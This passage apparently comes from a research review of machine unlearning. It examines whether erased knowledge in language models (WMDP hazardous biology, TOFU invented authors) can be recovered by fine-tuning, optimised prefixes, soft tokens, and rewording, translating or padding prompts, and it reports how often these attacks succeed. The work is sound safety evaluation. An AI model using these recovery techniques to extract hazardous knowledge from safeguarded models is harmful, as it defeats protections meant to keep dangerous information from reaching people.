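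The study also shows that information can be present in a model's weights without being readable from its activations on a given question, so an internal test that finds nothing does not prove the knowledge is gone. The logit lens, which reads the model's states after each layer as if they were the final output, got close to random accuracy at every layer of the RMU model, yet the knowledge came back after ten examples.

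But recovered accuracy doesn't always mean the model gives usable answers. With the optimised prefix, the RMU model could again hold a conversation about the WMDP questions, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. To score on the benchmark, the model only had to give the correct letter the highest probability among the four options.

### Whether a test can teach the answer

The most serious objection to recovery tests is that they may add the knowledge they are meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to both optimised prompts and fine-tuning in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

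Their argument about prompts starts with a calculation. Specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on six questions, so the search had no access to the answers to the other questions and could hardly have encoded them one by one. The prefix is long enough to contain those answers in principle, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits.

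Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters until it had memorised the biology test, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model. When they gave the prefix to the original model, which had never undergone unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried over something from the memorised test, or it may have helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Either way, accuracy can rise substantially even when no knowledge has been erased, so a study of an erased model should try the same kind of attack on the original model too.

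The problem is worse for soft tokens, which are vectors that an attacker can adjust freely and feed to the model in place of words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these attacks can elicit any information from a model. A successful attack is therefore not evidence that the information survived unlearning.

Fine-tuning a model on some questions can also help it answer others. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions improved substantially, though it could not have known the answers beforehand. They attribute the gain to regularities in how the benchmark was written. Some of it might simply come from hints in the training questions. The set has ten questions for each author,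 and one may hint at the answer to another unless the researchers avoided splitting an author's questions between training and testing.

A model can also work out a forgotten fact from others that it kept. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that facts can persist through correlated information. A correct answer then shows that the model can still produce the fact, but not that unlearning left the original memory in place.

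These objections cast considerable doubt on recoveries that use a heavily optimised prefix, but less on the recovery that used ten examples of general biology. Those examples are unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on them could still have taught the RMU model something about the test's format, so a stronger design would use training examples that don't overlap with the test in content or format.

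### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built such a design. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. After perfect unlearning of its founding date, the weights should not differ in any predictable way.

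Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect nearly independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups of 157. They make the model unlearn all five groups, retrain it on four and test it on the fifth. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it shouldn't teach the model the facts in the test. Unlearning uses plain text, while retraining and testing use multiple-choice questions, so the attack doesn't simply reverse the original training.

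They report the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the erased model) / (accuracy of the original model)

with both accuracies measured after retraining on the same four groups. Retraining the original model as well matters, because any benefit from practising the test format then appears in both numbers.

In Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% after RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, or training on random wrong answers. Part of that rate comes from guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the erased one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the erased model would have regained (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 81% of the accuracy above chance, which would still be most of the knowledge.

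For invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods fell below 35%. They also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. This control addresses the concern about re-teaching for that dataset, since learning some birthdays helped little with the rest. It also suggests that a rate below 35% is close to complete removal, provided the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Recently taught facts may be easier to remove, which is a reason for caution about TOFU, a dataset that many unlearning studies use and whose facts are also taught by fine-tuning.

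The researchers then tried the method on a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the facts stayed in the early layers. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to keep was 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83%.

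This model would make a good test case for circuit overlap. A curve that began in the middle of the network, as JPU's roughly does, would cover the layers where unlearning hid the birthdays but miss the earlier layers that stored them. Researchers could check whether overlap is low in the late layers even though they know the facts are intact.

A failed recovery is less informative than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Recovery can also fail because of the training settings. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but only after searching more extensively for settings than they did elsewhere.

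### Changing the question

Prompt attacks are weaker than fine-tuning but closer to what most attackers can do. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods across three model families. The attacks reworded biology questions from WMDP as conversations or poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, or added irrelevant text.

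Only one unlearning method, ELM, was clearly vulnerable to changes in the prompt. Adding irrelevant text in another language raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. Probes of the model's internal states also became much more accurate, so the added text seems to have disabled whatever was hiding the knowledge. RMU resisted every prompt change, and the probes found nothing useful in its model. Four other methods, including TAR, were also hard to attack, but their models had lost general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

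Jang and colleagues say that RMU removes knowledge robustly. Łucki and colleagues' results contradict this, since training on ten examples nearly restored the knowledge in an RMU version of the same base model. Both the prompts and the probes had missed knowledge that was still there.

Answer format complicates these comparisons. Only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were a valid letter, and its accuracy on those was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% overall. Jang and colleagues suggest that many recoveries in earlier work reflect changes in format. Feng and colleagues found an even larger effect. With an optimised prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice tests can obscure what an erased model writes freely.

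The opposite can also happen, as it did in the cybersecurity models Shone and Dunlap tested, so a letter score can overstate or understate what remains.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested free-form answers under attack. Microsoft Research presented the work in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 40 questions about two invented authors in TOFU. A second model wrote and revised the attack prompts, and a third scored how much of the forgotten answer each reply revealed. The attack success rate here is the percentage of replies that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

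| Measure | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (1 is best) | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Success rate, all eight kinds of attack | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Success rate, direct questions | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Success rate, multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |

AltPO rewards plausible alternative answers and penalises the original answer. The attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time before unlearning, so by this measure unlearning achieved very little.

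Some knowledge certainly survived. One reply from the NPO model reproduced a whole reference sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which it could not have guessed. But the success rates probably overstate the problem. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic score on only seven. Two of the three errors were plausible inventions scored as leaks. In one, the model had made up the professions of an author's parents and still scored 0.739. A model that had never learned about these authors might invent equally plausible answers, but Gupta and colleagues don't report the success rate for such a model. Their main example is also weak, because the model only had to guess that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

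Much of the gap between forget quality and attack success may come from the change of measure rather than the cleverness of the attacks. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the erased model with one that never saw the authors. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, but a test with 40 questions can easily miss one. The "direct" attacks were little more than plain questions with a request for a factual answer, and they worked about 80% of the time.

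When the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, only 2.95% of replies leaked the answer. This figure may understate the leakage, because they measured it by the wording shared with a reference answer. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference was in English, a correct reply in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, the three languages with no recorded leaks, would have scored close to zero.

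### Using recovery tests alongside overlap

Once researchers have ruled out re-teaching and guessing, a successful recovery proves that something survived unlearning, but a failed recovery shows only that the attack didn't work. Shankar and colleagues note that no standard benchmark yet tests erased models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the unlearning method, so most reported failed recoveries come from weaker attacks.

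Neither outcome locates the mechanism, but circuits can help. If the circuit overlap between jailbreaks and direct requests falls after unlearning, and brief fine-tuning on unrelated text then brings the harmful answers back, researchers could trace the circuits in the recovered model and compare them with those from before unlearning. A close match would suggest that fine-tuning had unblocked a mechanism that unlearning left intact, much as restoring a few dozen neurons did in the cybersecurity models, while a poor match would suggest a new route to the answer. Researchers should also fine-tune the original model in the same way, to measure how much circuits change when there is nothing to recover.

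None of these recovery studies tested Eraser, CKU or JPU. JPU's attack success rate of 4.44% on its own benchmark covers only prompt attacks. Fine-tuning the model for a few steps on harmless text would be a next test that takes little compute.

Deeb and Roger's retraining method would be harder to apply to these defences, because it needs facts that reveal nothing about one another. The ripple effect suggests that harmful answers are not independent. Retraining a model on some of them would probably make it more willing to write the rest, even if it had lost the details. To check whether the details survived, researchers would have to test specific facts that can't be guessed from the retraining data, and run the same test on a model that never learned those facts.
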